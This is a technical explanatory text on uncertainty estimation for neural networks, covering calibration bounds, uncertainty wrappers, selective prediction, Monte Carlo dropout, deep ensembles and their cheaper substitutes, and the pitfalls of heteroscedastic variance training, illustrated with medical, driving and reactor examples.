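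Finally, temperature scaling has no finite-sample guarantee, and Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, proved that it can't have a useful one without assumptions about the data. Their theorem covers every method that maps distinct scores to distinct scores, including Platt scaling. To see why, suppose that in one hospital each lesion has an even chance of malignancy whatever its score. In another, a coin toss has fixed the outcome in advance for each possible score, so that lesions scored 0.7312 are always malignant and those scored 0.7313 always benign. Because a continuous score almost never takes the same value twice, calibration data from the two hospitals look exactly alike. A guarantee about the frequency of malignancy at one exact score has to hold in both, so it has to be very loose. If it may fail 10% of the time, it must allow a calibration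 error of at least 0.2, however many calibration cases there are.

Real scores don't behave like those in the coin-toss hospital, and temperature scaling may still work very well on a given task despite the theorem. But only testing can provide evidence that it does, so the method belongs to the weakest grade of assurance, an observed regularity.

### Binning the scores to get a guarantee

The proof also suggests a solution, which is to use only a few distinct scores. Histogram binning divides the range of scores into B bins and replaces every score in a bin with the share of that bin's calibration cases that were positive (malignant, for example). Gupta and colleagues recommend bins with roughly equal numbers of cases. They set the boundaries with one part of the calibration data and compute the shares with the rest. Estimating the share in each bin is then an ordinary sampling problem,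 like estimating the share of defective parts in a batch. If N_b independent cases fall in a bin, the number of positives has a binomial distribution, regardless of the network or how the data are distributed.

Let π be the true share of positives in a bin, π̂ the observed share, V = π̂(1 − π̂) the variance of the labels, and δ the chance that the bound fails. Gupta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every bin satisfies

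|π − π̂| ≤ √(2V ln(3B/δ) / N_b) + 3 ln(3B/δ) / N_b.

Suppose there are ten bins, δ = 0.1, and 50 of the 1,000 lesions in one bin were malignant. The bound is 0.023 + 0.017 = 0.040, so the true share lies between about 1% and 9%. An exact binomial interval, allowing each of the ten bins a 1% chance of failure, is tighter and runs from 3.4% to 7.1%. If a hospital's biopsy threshold is 1%, the exact interval is enough to place the malignancy rate for the bin as a whole above the threshold, but the looser interval is not clearly above it.

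Binning loses detail because all lesions in the bin now have the same score. The guarantee applies to their average, so the bin may still mix patients at very different risk. More bins would separate them better but leave fewer cases in each. With several classes, developers usually bin each class separately, which can change which class has the highest score. Guo and colleagues found that this tended to lower accuracy, and that binning usually left a larger calibration error than temperature scaling. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, the error after binning was 2.7%.

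### Uncertainty wrappers

Kläs and Sembach (2019) introduced the uncertainty wrapper, which groups cases by the conditions in which the model is working rather than by its score. It treats the model as a black box and feeds facts such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that sorts cases into groups called leaves. Each leaf gets an upper bound on the model's error rate, at a confidence level that the developer chooses. A separate component estimates the chance that the system is outside its intended scope, for instance because GPS places the car in another country. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) adds that the cases used to set the bounds must be representative of the intended use and must not have been used to build the tree.

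Unlike temperature scaling, a wrapper could separate the two scanners in the earlier example. An engineer can also read the wrapper and may notice that a leaf makes no physical sense.

Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested an uncertainty wrapper on a model that recognizes German traffic signs, using photographs with artificial rain, haze, dirt and blur. Each sign appeared in up to ten successive frames, and a majority vote over the frames so far reduced the error rate from 7.9% to 5.6%. The wrapper required at least 200 calibration cases per leaf of its decision tree and set its bounds at 99.9% confidence. For 65.9% of cases, it bounded the chance of error at 0.72% or less. Multiplying the error probabilities of the separate frames, as if they were independent, gave badly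 overconfident results, because conditions such as fog affect successive frames together.

The same dependence makes the 99.9% figure less reliable. Standard bounds on an error rate assume independent cases, but these calibration images came from only 392 original series, each reused in 28 settings. The bounds held on the test series, though the researchers had built those series the same way.

A medical application has a similar weakness. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) wrapped networks that identify blood cell types and used the results to bound each type's share of a sample. Their nearly 2.3 million calibration cells came from just 33 donors, all healthy. If errors cluster by donor, the effective sample size for a new patient is closer to 33.

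Conformal prediction also gives a guarantee for any model, but its guarantee is about a prediction set, whereas a wrapper keeps the model's single answer and puts an upper limit on the chance that it is wrong. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, SAFECOMP 2023 workshops) compared the two with a method built into the model. The wrapper gave the most reliable error probabilities for single answers, a task for which, as the paper points out, conformal prediction was never meant. For prediction sets, a combination of the two adapted best to individual cases. The comparison came from the institute that develops the wrapper, and the results are roughly what the designs suggest. An engineer who needs one answer and a limit on its error rate has good reason to consider wrappers.

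### Abstaining below a threshold

Often a hospital doesn't need a probability for every scan. It needs to know that when the system does answer, it is rarely wrong. In selective prediction, the system answers if its confidence score is at least some threshold t and otherwise passes the case to a person. The developer then counts the errors among the accepted calibration cases. If there are k errors in n accepted cases, the upper bound U on the true error rate solves

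Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n, i) · U^i · (1 − U)^(n−i) = δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from n. The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true rate is U. With 4 errors in 1,000 accepted cases and δ = 0.05, U is 0.91%. If the true rate were higher than that, so few errors would turn up less than 5% of the time.

This calculation is valid for a threshold fixed in advance. If a developer tries several thresholds and keeps the one that looks best, its error rate on the calibration set will tend to be lower than its true error rate. The simplest remedy is to divide δ by the number of thresholds, so that the bounds all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if the hospital wants an error rate of at most 2% with 95% confidence and tries five thresholds on 2,000 calibration scans, each bound uses δ = 0.05/5 = 0.01.

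| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 1 | 0.17% | 1.1% |
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.50% | 1.3% |
| 0.90 | 1,300 | 13 | 1.00% | 1.8% |
| 0.80 | 1,600 | 28 | 1.75% | 2.7% |
| 0.70 | 1,800 | 54 | 3.00% | 4.1% |

The hospital should choose a threshold of 0.90, at which the system answers 65% of scans and leaves the rest to doctors. At 0.80, the system made 28 errors in 1,600 cases. That observed rate is below 2%, but it isn't enough evidence that the true rate is also below 2%.

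The bound comes from counting errors above a threshold, so it doesn't require calibrated scores, and a badly calibrated network is adequate if it ranks cases well. A developer who also uses temperature scaling must fix the temperature on other data before counting errors, because it can change which scans pass the threshold. The bound requires the calibration scans to be independent and to come from the same source as the scans in use. It also covers only the average over accepted cases. If 1% of the accepted scans show a rare tumour and the system misses every one, the expected result is the 13 errors in 1,300 shown in the table.

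Accuracy usually matters more than calibration when a developer chooses a model for a system that can abstain. Minderer and colleagues compared two networks using a fixed penalty for abstaining and a larger one for a wrong answer. The first network's error rate was 8 percentage points lower than the second's, but its calibration error was 0.009 higher. The first had the lower overall penalty at every abstention rate up to about 70%, and they found the same result in the other model families they tested.

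## What do Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles measure?

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles collect several predictions for the same input and use the disagreement among them to estimate epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from not knowing the right model. Temperature scaling and binning start from the outputs of one trained network, so they can't show whether a second network, trained equally well on the same scans, would have given a different prediction.

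### Many passes or many networks

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. At each training step, the software switches off each hidden unit with probability p, the dropout rate, and multiplies the outputs of the remaining units by 1/(1 − p) to keep the expected total the same. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same scan through the network many times, with a new random choice of units on each pass. The average of the softmax scores is the prediction, and their spread measures how much the passes disagree.

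Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles in 2017. The developer trains several networks with the same architecture on the same data. The networks differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The prediction is again an average. Older ensemble methods often trained each member on a different random sample of the data. According to *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026), this can reduce accuracy with deep networks because each member trains on fewer distinct examples.

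### Splitting the variance

Suppose that each of K networks outputs a mean μ_k and a noise variance σ_k² for the stopping distance of a car. Picking one network at random and drawing a distance from its distribution gives a mixture, whose mean μ̄ is the average of the μ_k. A variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so the mixture has variance

V = (1/K) Σ (σ_k² + μ_k²) − μ̄²

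The average of μ_k² minus μ̄² equals the average squared distance of the members from μ̄. The total therefore splits into two parts:

V = (1/K) Σ σ_k² + (1/K) Σ (μ_k − μ̄)²

The first part is the average noise, an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the disagreement, an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If five networks predict 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 m, each with a noise variance of 4 m², the mean is 40 m and the disagreement is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2 m². The total variance is 4 + 2 = 6 m². If the errors are normal, the 95% interval is 35.2 to 44.8 m, compared with 36.1 to 43.9 m for the noise alone.

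The disagreement among ensemble members indicates how far the prediction of a network trained with another seed would probably be from their average, not how far that average is from the truth. Adding members makes the average steadier, but the disagreement approaches a fixed value rather than zero.

### Splitting the entropy

Class labels have no variance, so the usual split for classifiers uses entropy, measured here in bits. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' averaged probabilities, and the aleatoric part is the average of the networks' entropies. The difference is the mutual information, which estimates how much someone would learn about the label from finding out which network was right. Here are three pairs of networks judging whether a lesion is malignant.

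| Probabilities of malignancy | Average | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

A hospital that sees only the average gets 0.5 in all three cases. In the first, every network gives a probability of about 0.5, which suggests that the image itself is ambiguous. In the last, some networks give probabilities near 0 and others near 1, so training on more scans of similar lesions might resolve the disagreement.

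Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, derived an approximation for the mutual information when data are plentiful and the model is correct. With two classes, it is about v / (2q(1 − q)) in natural-log units, where q is the true probability and v is the variance of the model's estimate of q. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of training cases. The same v gives about five times as much mutual information when q is 0.05 as when it is 0.5. The measure is therefore highest where the outcome is nearly certain but the model's estimate of q still varies widely.

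### Is dropout Bayesian?

Exact Bayesian inference would produce a probability distribution over a network's weights, called the posterior, but it is infeasible for modern networks. Variational inference approximates the posterior with the closest distribution from a simpler family.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that dropout training already performs such a search. Their proof covers networks of any depth with dropout before every weight layer. These networks approximate a deep Gaussian process, which stacks several layers of probability distributions over functions. In dropout's family of distributions, a unit's weights either have their learned values or are all zero, and the dropout rate is the probability of zero. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) explains that ordinary dropout training, with a penalty on the squared weights, then maximises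 the variational objective without extra computation. Each pass at prediction time draws one network from the approximate posterior.

The weak point of Monte Carlo dropout is the dropout rate, which the user sets and training does not adjust, as *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) points out. Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the spread of the predictions therefore depends on the user's choice and need not shrink as data accumulate.

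A toy model shows the problem. Suppose a braking estimator ignores its input and outputs the sum of 100 equal units, and the measured stopping distances average 40 m. If s is the expected output, training with dropout and squared error minimises

(40 − s)² + r·s²/100, where r = p/(1 − p),

plus a constant. The second term is the variance that dropout adds to the output. The best s is close to 40, and the standard deviation between passes is 1.3 m at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 4.0 m at a rate of 0.5. The number of measurements does not appear in the formula, so ten stops and ten million stops give the same spread. If single stops vary with a standard deviation of 2 m, the uncertainty about their mean should fall from 0.6 m with ten stops to under a millimetre with ten million. The size of the network matters too. With 10,000 units and a rate of 0.1, the spread is only 0.13 m.

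*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc et al., 2021) questions whether MC dropout soundly approximates a posterior at all. The toy model gives some idea why. With a single unit and a dropout rate of 0.1, a tenth of the passes output 0 m and the rest output exactly 40 m. As a posterior, this would assign 10% probability to a mean stopping distance of 0 m and none to a mean of 39 or 41 m. In larger networks these clusters blur together, but they still come from switching units off at random, not from the data.

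One reply to Osband's objection is to choose the dropout rate better. *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation* (2021) notes that most users set the rate arbitrarily, often to 0.5, or try a grid of values. Concrete Dropout replaces dropout's on-off switch with a continuous approximation so that training can learn the rate. This answers the objection in principle. The fit to the data favours a low rate, while another term in the variational objective favours a spread-out posterior. That other term counts for less as the data grow, so the learned rate can fall.

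A grid search is a weaker justification for a dropout rate if the developer picks the rate for its accuracy. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) reports a search in which accuracy peaked at dropout rates between 8% and 18%, and the researchers chose 12.5%. In the toy model, going from 8% to 18% multiplies the variance by 2.5, so rates with similar accuracy can give very different uncertainties.

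Another reply is that the passes are useful regardless of what they sample. *Bayesian Neural Networks* describes a galaxy-shape classifier whose calibration was much better, though still imperfect, with 30 dropout passes. Results like this justify using the method where someone has tested it, but not treating its variance as a posterior variance on a new task. The criticism has continued, most recently in *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025).

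### Why do ensembles work?

Deep ensembles were introduced without a Bayesian derivation, and researchers have debated why they work ever since. The usual Bayesian explanation is that training from different starting points leads to different modes, which are separate regions of weight space where the loss is low. On this view, the members are good samples from the posterior, and averaging them approximates exact Bayesian inference. Dropout passes, by contrast, are all variations on one trained network. In 2018, Beluch and colleagues gave the simpler additional reason that ensemble members have more capacity, because they use all their units at prediction time while dropout switches some off.

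Jain and Bates offer a frequentist account, based on what would happen if someone repeated the whole experiment. They start with the bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by giving the existing training cases random weights and retraining. They prove that the mutual information among bootstrapped models approaches the Bayesian value as the amount of data grows. They split this estimate into a part due to reweighting the data and a part due to the random seed. A deep ensemble varies only the seed, so it can measure only the second part.

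To see how much that leaves out, they trained an ensemble on each of up to 25 reweighted copies of the data, with up to 25 networks per copy. The table gives the average size of each quantity relative to the seed part. The last column, calculated from the other two, is roughly the share of the whole bootstrap estimate that an ordinary ensemble captured.

| Task | Training cases | Data part | Ordinary ensemble | Share captured |
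|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 88% |
| Web photographs (ImageNet) | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 | 71% |
| News topics | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 64% |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 51% |

The seed part was larger than the data part on all four tasks, and ensembles ranked cases by uncertainty in nearly the same order as the seed part, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Jain and Bates cite Jiménez and colleagues, who reported a similar pattern for regression. But on skin lesions, the only medical task, an ensemble missed about half of the total uncertainty. Jain and Bates suggest that a developer who wants less uncertainty may do better to train a bigger ensemble than to collect more data. That seems poor advice for a hospital with 900 images, since the data part is two-thirds as large as the seed part.

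The theory also has a gap, because the proof assumes that the model is correct and that only one setting of the weights fits best. If training always found that setting, the seed would make no difference and all the members would be identical. In the experiments the members differ, so the theorem does not cover the networks whose success it is meant to explain. Jain and Bates acknowledge that these assumptions look doubtful for deep networks, and they offer their account as a complement to the Bayesian one. The measurements are useful even without the theorem, because they show what an ensemble leaves out.

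### Neither method guarantees coverage

An interval from dropout passes or ensemble members has no guaranteed coverage, either for one case or on average. Any assurance about its coverage comes from past experiments, unless the user assumes that the Bayesian model is right and the approximation is close.

Agreement among ensemble members is weak evidence that they are right, because they share training data, inputs and architecture. Suppose five networks learn to predict stopping distances from drives on dry roads, with no friction sensor. On a wet road, they may all predict about 30 m when the car needs 50 m. Their predictions could differ by only a few centimetres, and adding ten more networks with new seeds would not reveal the error. Similarly, if a hospital consistently labelled one type of malignant lesion as benign, every member would learn the mistake.

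### Errors left at high confidence

When a system hands doubtful cases to a fallback, the dangerous outcome is a wrong answer with high confidence. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020) compared methods on this outcome, using two rates calculated at each confidence threshold. The remaining error rate is the share of all test images that the system accepts and gets wrong, and the remaining accuracy rate is the share that it accepts and gets right.

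The experiments used three image datasets: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs. Most results come from a six-layer network with a dropout rate of 0.5. The ensemble had seven members and dropout used 100 forward passes, numbers chosen to show each method at its best. Five members worked well, and having more than seven brought no further improvement. Dropout gave good results with 10 to 20 passes and slightly better ones with 100.

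Ensembles had the best trade-off overall. On CIFAR-10, a high enough threshold cut the remaining error from almost 12% to 2% but reduced the remaining accuracy to 75%. The system then answered 77% of the images, was wrong on about one in 40 of those, and sent the other 23% to the fallback. On the digits, an ensemble reduced the remaining error from 0.3% to below 0.1% with little loss of accuracy. Dropout reached a lower error but lost almost 4% of accuracy. Henne and colleagues warn that differences on the digits often involve only a handful of images.

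Dropout's results were less impressive on traffic signs, the task closest to driving. Dropout performed about as well as a plain softmax score, although a high softmax threshold could not reduce the remaining error as much. On VGG16, a much larger network, the dropout passes barely varied on any of the three datasets, even after the researchers added more dropout layers. They suspect that the network had learned many redundant paths to the same answer. This fits the toy model, in which more units mean less spread. A developer who adds dropout to a large network should therefore check that the passes vary before using their spread as a warning.

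### Tables, time series and a synthetic curve

Blørstad and colleagues compared Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles with a single network and with BatchEnsemble, a kind of ensemble that needs less computation, on five tabular datasets and two time series. The ensembles had ten members, the dropout rate was 0.1, and the researchers repeated each experiment with five seeds. In the regression tasks, every network also output a noise variance, so they could separate noise from the rest of the total uncertainty.

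| Data | Method | Noise | Disagreement | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | Deep ensemble | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| California house prices | Dropout | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| Diabetes progression | Deep ensemble | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.026 |
| Diabetes progression | Dropout | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.053 |

These variances are for targets scaled from 0 to 1. On the house prices, both methods had a typical error of about 0.1, which corresponds to a variance of about 0.01. The ensemble's total variance was close to that, while dropout's was more than twice as large. So dropout left the network underconfident here, whereas it had almost no effect on VGG16. Neither result is surprising if the spread depends mainly on the dropout rate and the architecture.

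Blørstad and colleagues conclude that BatchEnsemble clearly beats dropout and matches deep ensembles, but their detailed results are more mixed. On the breast cancer and vowel-sound data, all four methods performed about equally on most measures, and on diabetes progression dropout tied with the ensembles on negative log-likelihood. The methods differed more clearly on the income data and the time series, and the differences were often larger under distribution shift. The researchers also used one fixed dropout rate throughout, so tuning it might have narrowed the gap between dropout and the other methods.

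Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, tested both methods on synthetic data with known noise. They generated 1,000 points around a wavy curve, with noise whose standard deviation rose from 0.1 at the ends to 1.0 in the middle. Dropout at a rate of 25% gave an uncertainty band of nearly constant width, too wide in some places and too narrow in others. The ensemble's band followed the true one closely. However, as the paper describes the methods, only the ensemble's networks were trained to output a variance. The ensemble's better result may therefore come more from predicting the noise than from using several networks.

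### Predicting critical heat flux

The critical heat flux is the point at which a heated surface in a boiling system suddenly loses much of its cooling. Exceeding it can damage the fuel in a nuclear reactor. In *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested ensembles of 20 networks, Bayesian neural networks and deep Gaussian processes on measurements of dryout, where the film of liquid on the surface disappears. They did not test Monte Carlo dropout. In their hybrid models, the Biasi correlation, an older engineering formula, gives a first estimate and the network predicts the correction.

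| Biasi hybrid, 7,350 training points | Mean error | Root-mean-square error | Mean stated standard deviation | Miscalibration area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 1.8% | 2.8% | 1.3% | 0.077 |
| Bayesian network | 2.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 0.023 |
| Deep Gaussian process | 4.2% | 5.8% | 1.8% | 0.156 |

The miscalibration area is the gap between the expected and observed distributions of errors, and zero is perfect. The ensemble was the most accurate and the Bayesian network the best calibrated. Furlong and colleagues prefer the ensemble for possible use in reactor software, partly because its predicted uncertainties are small. But small uncertainties are an advantage only if they are correct, and these average less than half the root-mean-square error. This is probably because the ensemble's networks predicted only a value, so the spread of their predictions reflects disagreement between the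 networks but not measurement noise. The Bayesian network also output a standard deviation.

The same study also has an example of members agreeing on wrong answers. With only nine training points, the Biasi hybrid ensemble had a mean error of 6.1% but a mean stated standard deviation of 1.9%. All 20 members started from the same formula, so they shared whatever errors the networks had too little data to correct. (Rankings of methods on so few points are unstable.)

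*Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification* (Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues, 2026) used a larger selection from the same database but tested neither dropout nor ordinary ensembles. With a coverage target of 95%, conformal intervals of constant width covered 93.1% of the test cases, and those whose width varied with the input covered 96.9%. A heteroscedastic network reached 97.2%, with intervals about as narrow as the varying conformal ones. The 97.2% figure calls for caution because the researchers discarded heteroscedastic models that missed the coverage target at evaluation.

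The two studies can't be combined to rank all these methods. Cazzola and colleagues included a second kind of boiling failure and used different inputs. Their basic network also had a root-mean-square error of 10.1%, compared with 3.0% for the other study's ensemble without a physics formula.

### What the methods cost

Monte Carlo dropout requires training and storing only one network, but running it many times for each prediction. A deep ensemble requires training and storing a separate network for each member.

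| Method | Training runs | Stored networks | Passes per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dropout, 20 passes | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Dropout, 100 passes | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Ensemble of 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If one pass takes 10 milliseconds and the passes run one after another, a car at 100 km/h travels 1.9 m while an ensemble of seven networks computes its answer, 5.6 m during 20 dropout passes and 28 m during 100. Running the passes in parallel shortens the delay but needs more hardware. If dropout affects only the last layers, the earlier layers need to run only once per input. A hospital that reads scans overnight can ignore the delay, and may care more about the computation needed to train seven networks.

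### Cheaper substitutes for large models

When a model is too large to train several times, developers can use a substitute for a deep ensemble. Most substitutes save money by making the members share something. In BatchEnsemble, all members share one weight matrix per layer, and each member has its own short vectors that rescale the layer's inputs and outputs, and optionally its own bias. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, ten separate networks need 10 million weights, while BatchEnsemble needs about 1.03 million. The saving is smaller for narrow layers. With 32 inputs and 32 outputs, BatchEnsemble needs 1,984 numbers instead of 10,240. The software must still compute every member's output, but it can do so in one combined pass.

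Researchers disagree about whether BatchEnsemble's members differ enough. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) found in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* that on CIFAR-10 and related image sets, BatchEnsemble performed much like a single network in accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar images. On handwritten digits, its members were nearly identical. Blørstad and colleagues, who got good results on tables and time series, suggest that convolutional image networks already share so many weights that BatchEnsemble's small vectors can't make the members diverse. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain the result on digits, because Zamyatin and colleagues used a network without convolutions there. In Blørstad and colleagues' own tests on a ten-layer network, BatchEnsemble performed best when applied to all ten layers and significantly worse when applied to fewer than eight.

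Gillis and Trappenberg survey many other shortcuts. A snapshot ensemble consists of copies of one network, saved once per cycle as the learning rate repeatedly rises and falls during a single training run. SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian) fits a normal distribution to the weights that training passes through and samples networks from it. These samples stay near one solution, so SWAG misses the differences between separate solutions. MultiSWAG captures some of those differences by running SWAG from several starting points, but this again requires several training runs. They judge that the strongest uncertainty estimates come from complete networks that reach different solutions.

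Other methods leave most of the network fixed. A last-layer ensemble trains several output layers on top of the same earlier layers, and a last-layer Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the final weights of a finished network. Both are practical for very large models, but they can't detect errors in the earlier layers. If those layers turn a rare tumour and a harmless cyst into the same internal features, each output layer produces the same output for both. Fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained model has a similar limit, because the copies inherit the same pretraining.

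Jain and Bates tried to avoid retraining altogether. They imitated 100 bootstrapped models of a small digit classifier using influence functions, which estimate how the weights would change if some training cases counted more or less. The resulting uncertainties correlated with those from dropout but were about ten times smaller. Jain and Bates suspect that the method missed the randomness of training because it started from a single trained network.

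Distance-aware methods make one pass and measure how far the network's internal features for an input lie from those of the training data, rather than measuring disagreement between predictions. Gillis and Trappenberg rate several of them among the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, with a small fraction of the computation an ensemble needs. However, these methods give the system only one built-in measure of uncertainty and no set of predictions to split into noise and disagreement.

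## How does a network learn to predict a variance, and how does it fail?

A deep ensemble's variance has two parts, noise and disagreement, and the noise part is the average of the variances its members predict. Each member has to learn to predict a variance from data that contain stopping distances but no variances. The usual method is heteroscedastic regression, in which the size of the noise depends on the input. For example, stopping distances vary more on a patchy road than on a uniformly dry one.

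Nix and Weigend (1994), in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, gave a network two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). They assumed a distribution for the errors and trained both outputs by maximum likelihood, that is, by minimising the NLL. They tested the method on artificial data with normally distributed noise of varying size, then on laser measurements whose only noise was a known rounding error. On the laser data, the predicted error bars showed where the model itself was wrong.

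### The loss and its two gradients

For normally distributed (Gaussian) errors, the NLL of one case is, apart from a constant,

L = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first term penalises large variances and the second penalises variances that are small compared with the squared error. If the braking estimator misses a stopping distance by 3 m, the loss is 4.5 at a variance of 1 m², 1.6 at 9 m² and 2.3 at 100 m². Training changes the two outputs according to the gradients

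∂L/∂μ = (μ − y) / σ²

∂L/∂σ² = (σ² − (y − μ)²) / (2σ⁴)

The second gradient is zero when the variance σ² equals the squared error. If many cases have nearly the same input, their gradients cancel when σ² equals their average squared error, so the network can learn a variance even though the training data contain none. Passing the raw output r through a function such as log(1 + e^r) keeps the variance positive.

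### Neglect of hard regions

The gradient for the mean is the error divided by the predicted variance, so a large variance can weaken the correction to a bad prediction. Suppose the estimator misses one stop by 1 m and reports a variance of 1 m², and misses another by 10 m and reports 100 m². The gradients for the mean have sizes 1/1 = 1 and 10/100 = 0.1, so the stop with ten times the error has a tenth of the influence on the mean. Training on squared error would give gradients of 1 and 10. In general, once the predicted variance matches the squared error, the size of the gradient is one over the size of the error, and it shrinks as the error grows.

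Nix and Weigend counted this weighting as an advantage because it improved performance on new data. Giving noisy cases less weight makes sense, but a network also predicts a high variance in regions where it hasn't yet learned the pattern, so the loss gives those regions less weight too, as if they were noisy.

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed that training with the Gaussian NLL can fail badly even on a very easy problem. The data followed a sine curve of height 0.4, with noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained on squared error found the best possible mean in 100,000 updates, but one trained with the Gaussian NLL still fit poorly after ten million. Changing the optimiser, the architecture or the training settings did not help.

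The network first learned roughly the best straight line and a variance that matched the errors around it. That solution is stable because errors above and below the line cancel. The network then began to fit the curve from one end, and its predicted variance there fell, which gave the well-fitted points even more weight. If the network predicts a flat line through a full cycle of this curve, the average squared error is 0.08, while the noise variance in a well-fitted part is 0.0001. A point in the badly fitted part then has 1/800 of the weight of a point in the well-fitted part. Seitzer and colleagues treated the weights as probabilities of sampling each point, and found that the probability for points in the badly fitted part fell from about one in 1,000 to one in 100,000.

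The same pattern appeared on a task of predicting physical motion. A network trained with the NLL predicted easy cases very accurately but made large errors, with high predicted variances, on a fraction of the others. Those neglected cases were the most important to predict correctly because they contained the non-trivial physical interactions.

### Reweighting the loss with β-NLL

The remedy that Seitzer and colleagues propose, called β-NLL, multiplies each case's loss by σ^(2β), where β is between 0 and 1. The software treats this factor as a constant when it computes gradients. The mean's gradient becomes

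(μ − y) / σ^(2 − 2β)

The gradient for the stop missed by 10 m has size 0.1 at β = 0, 10/10 = 1 at β = 0.5, and 10 at β = 1. The gradient for the stop missed by 1 m has size 1 at all three values of β. The two stops therefore have equal influence at β = 0.5, and at β = 1 the mean's gradient is the same as for squared error.

The factor must be treated as a constant. Otherwise the loss at β = 1 would be ½σ² log σ² + ½(y − μ)², and the best variance would be 1/e, or about 0.37, whatever the error. A constant factor changes only the size of each step, so the variance's gradient is still zero where σ² equals the squared error. In the experiments, β = 0.5 generally gave the best compromise between accuracy and likelihood. β-NLL doesn't measure model quality, so developers should monitor training with the ordinary NLL.

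Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Homoscedasticity* that the NLL neglects rare cases most, such as unusually old faces in data for estimating age. They train the mean on a squared error that gives more weight to rare cases and to those with a larger predicted standard deviation. For ages with fewer than 20 training examples, this loss reduced the average error from 13.4 years with ordinary squared error to 10.8 on one face dataset, and from 25.5 to 23.3 on another. Weighting only by rarity gave errors of 11.5 and 22.8 years. The experiment is good evidence for giving rare cases more weight, but it doesn't show much about whether the NLL neglects them, because ordinary squared error does not weight cases by their variance.

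### Variance collapse

Large networks can fit their training points exactly, noise included. The error y − μ is then zero, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the variance is 1/(2σ²). This is always positive, so training keeps lowering the variance, and the gradient grows as the variance shrinks. The loss has no lower limit, and with zero error it falls from −2.3 at a variance of 0.01 to −4.6 at 0.0001. If the network is off by 3 m on a new stop and predicts a variance of 0.01 m², the loss is about 448.

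The predicted variance is too small even before the network fits the training data exactly, because errors on training cases are smaller than errors on new ones. Suppose stopping distances at a given speed have a noise variance of 4 m², and the network predicts the average of five training stops at that speed. Its expected squared error is 3.2 m² on those five stops and 4.8 m² on new ones. If it memorises a single stop instead, the expected squared error is 0 on that stop and 8 m² on new ones. Regier (2026), in *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation*, gives the general rule that the gap between training and new errors is twice the covariance between a training value and the prediction fitted to it.

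Stopping training early limits the collapse but leaves the mean less accurate. In one of Regier's runs, the mean improved for 337 passes through the data, while the calibration of the variance got steadily worse. The validation likelihood was best at pass 278, when the variance was already too small and the mean was still improving.

### Features that serve the mean but not the variance

The "faithful" loss, which Stirn and colleagues proposed in 2023, protects the mean by letting only the mean's error train the layers that the mean and variance outputs share. The mean is trained exactly as it would be with squared error, and the variance output has to use whatever features result.

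Those features may lack the information needed to predict the variance. Suppose that speed determines the average stopping distance and the patchiness of the road affects only the spread. A network trained on the mean can discard the patchiness without losing accuracy, and a variance output attached to its last layer then cannot recover it. The features might also encode the patchiness in a form that a simple output can't decode. For example, a linear output cannot represent a variance that grows in every direction away from some region of feature space.

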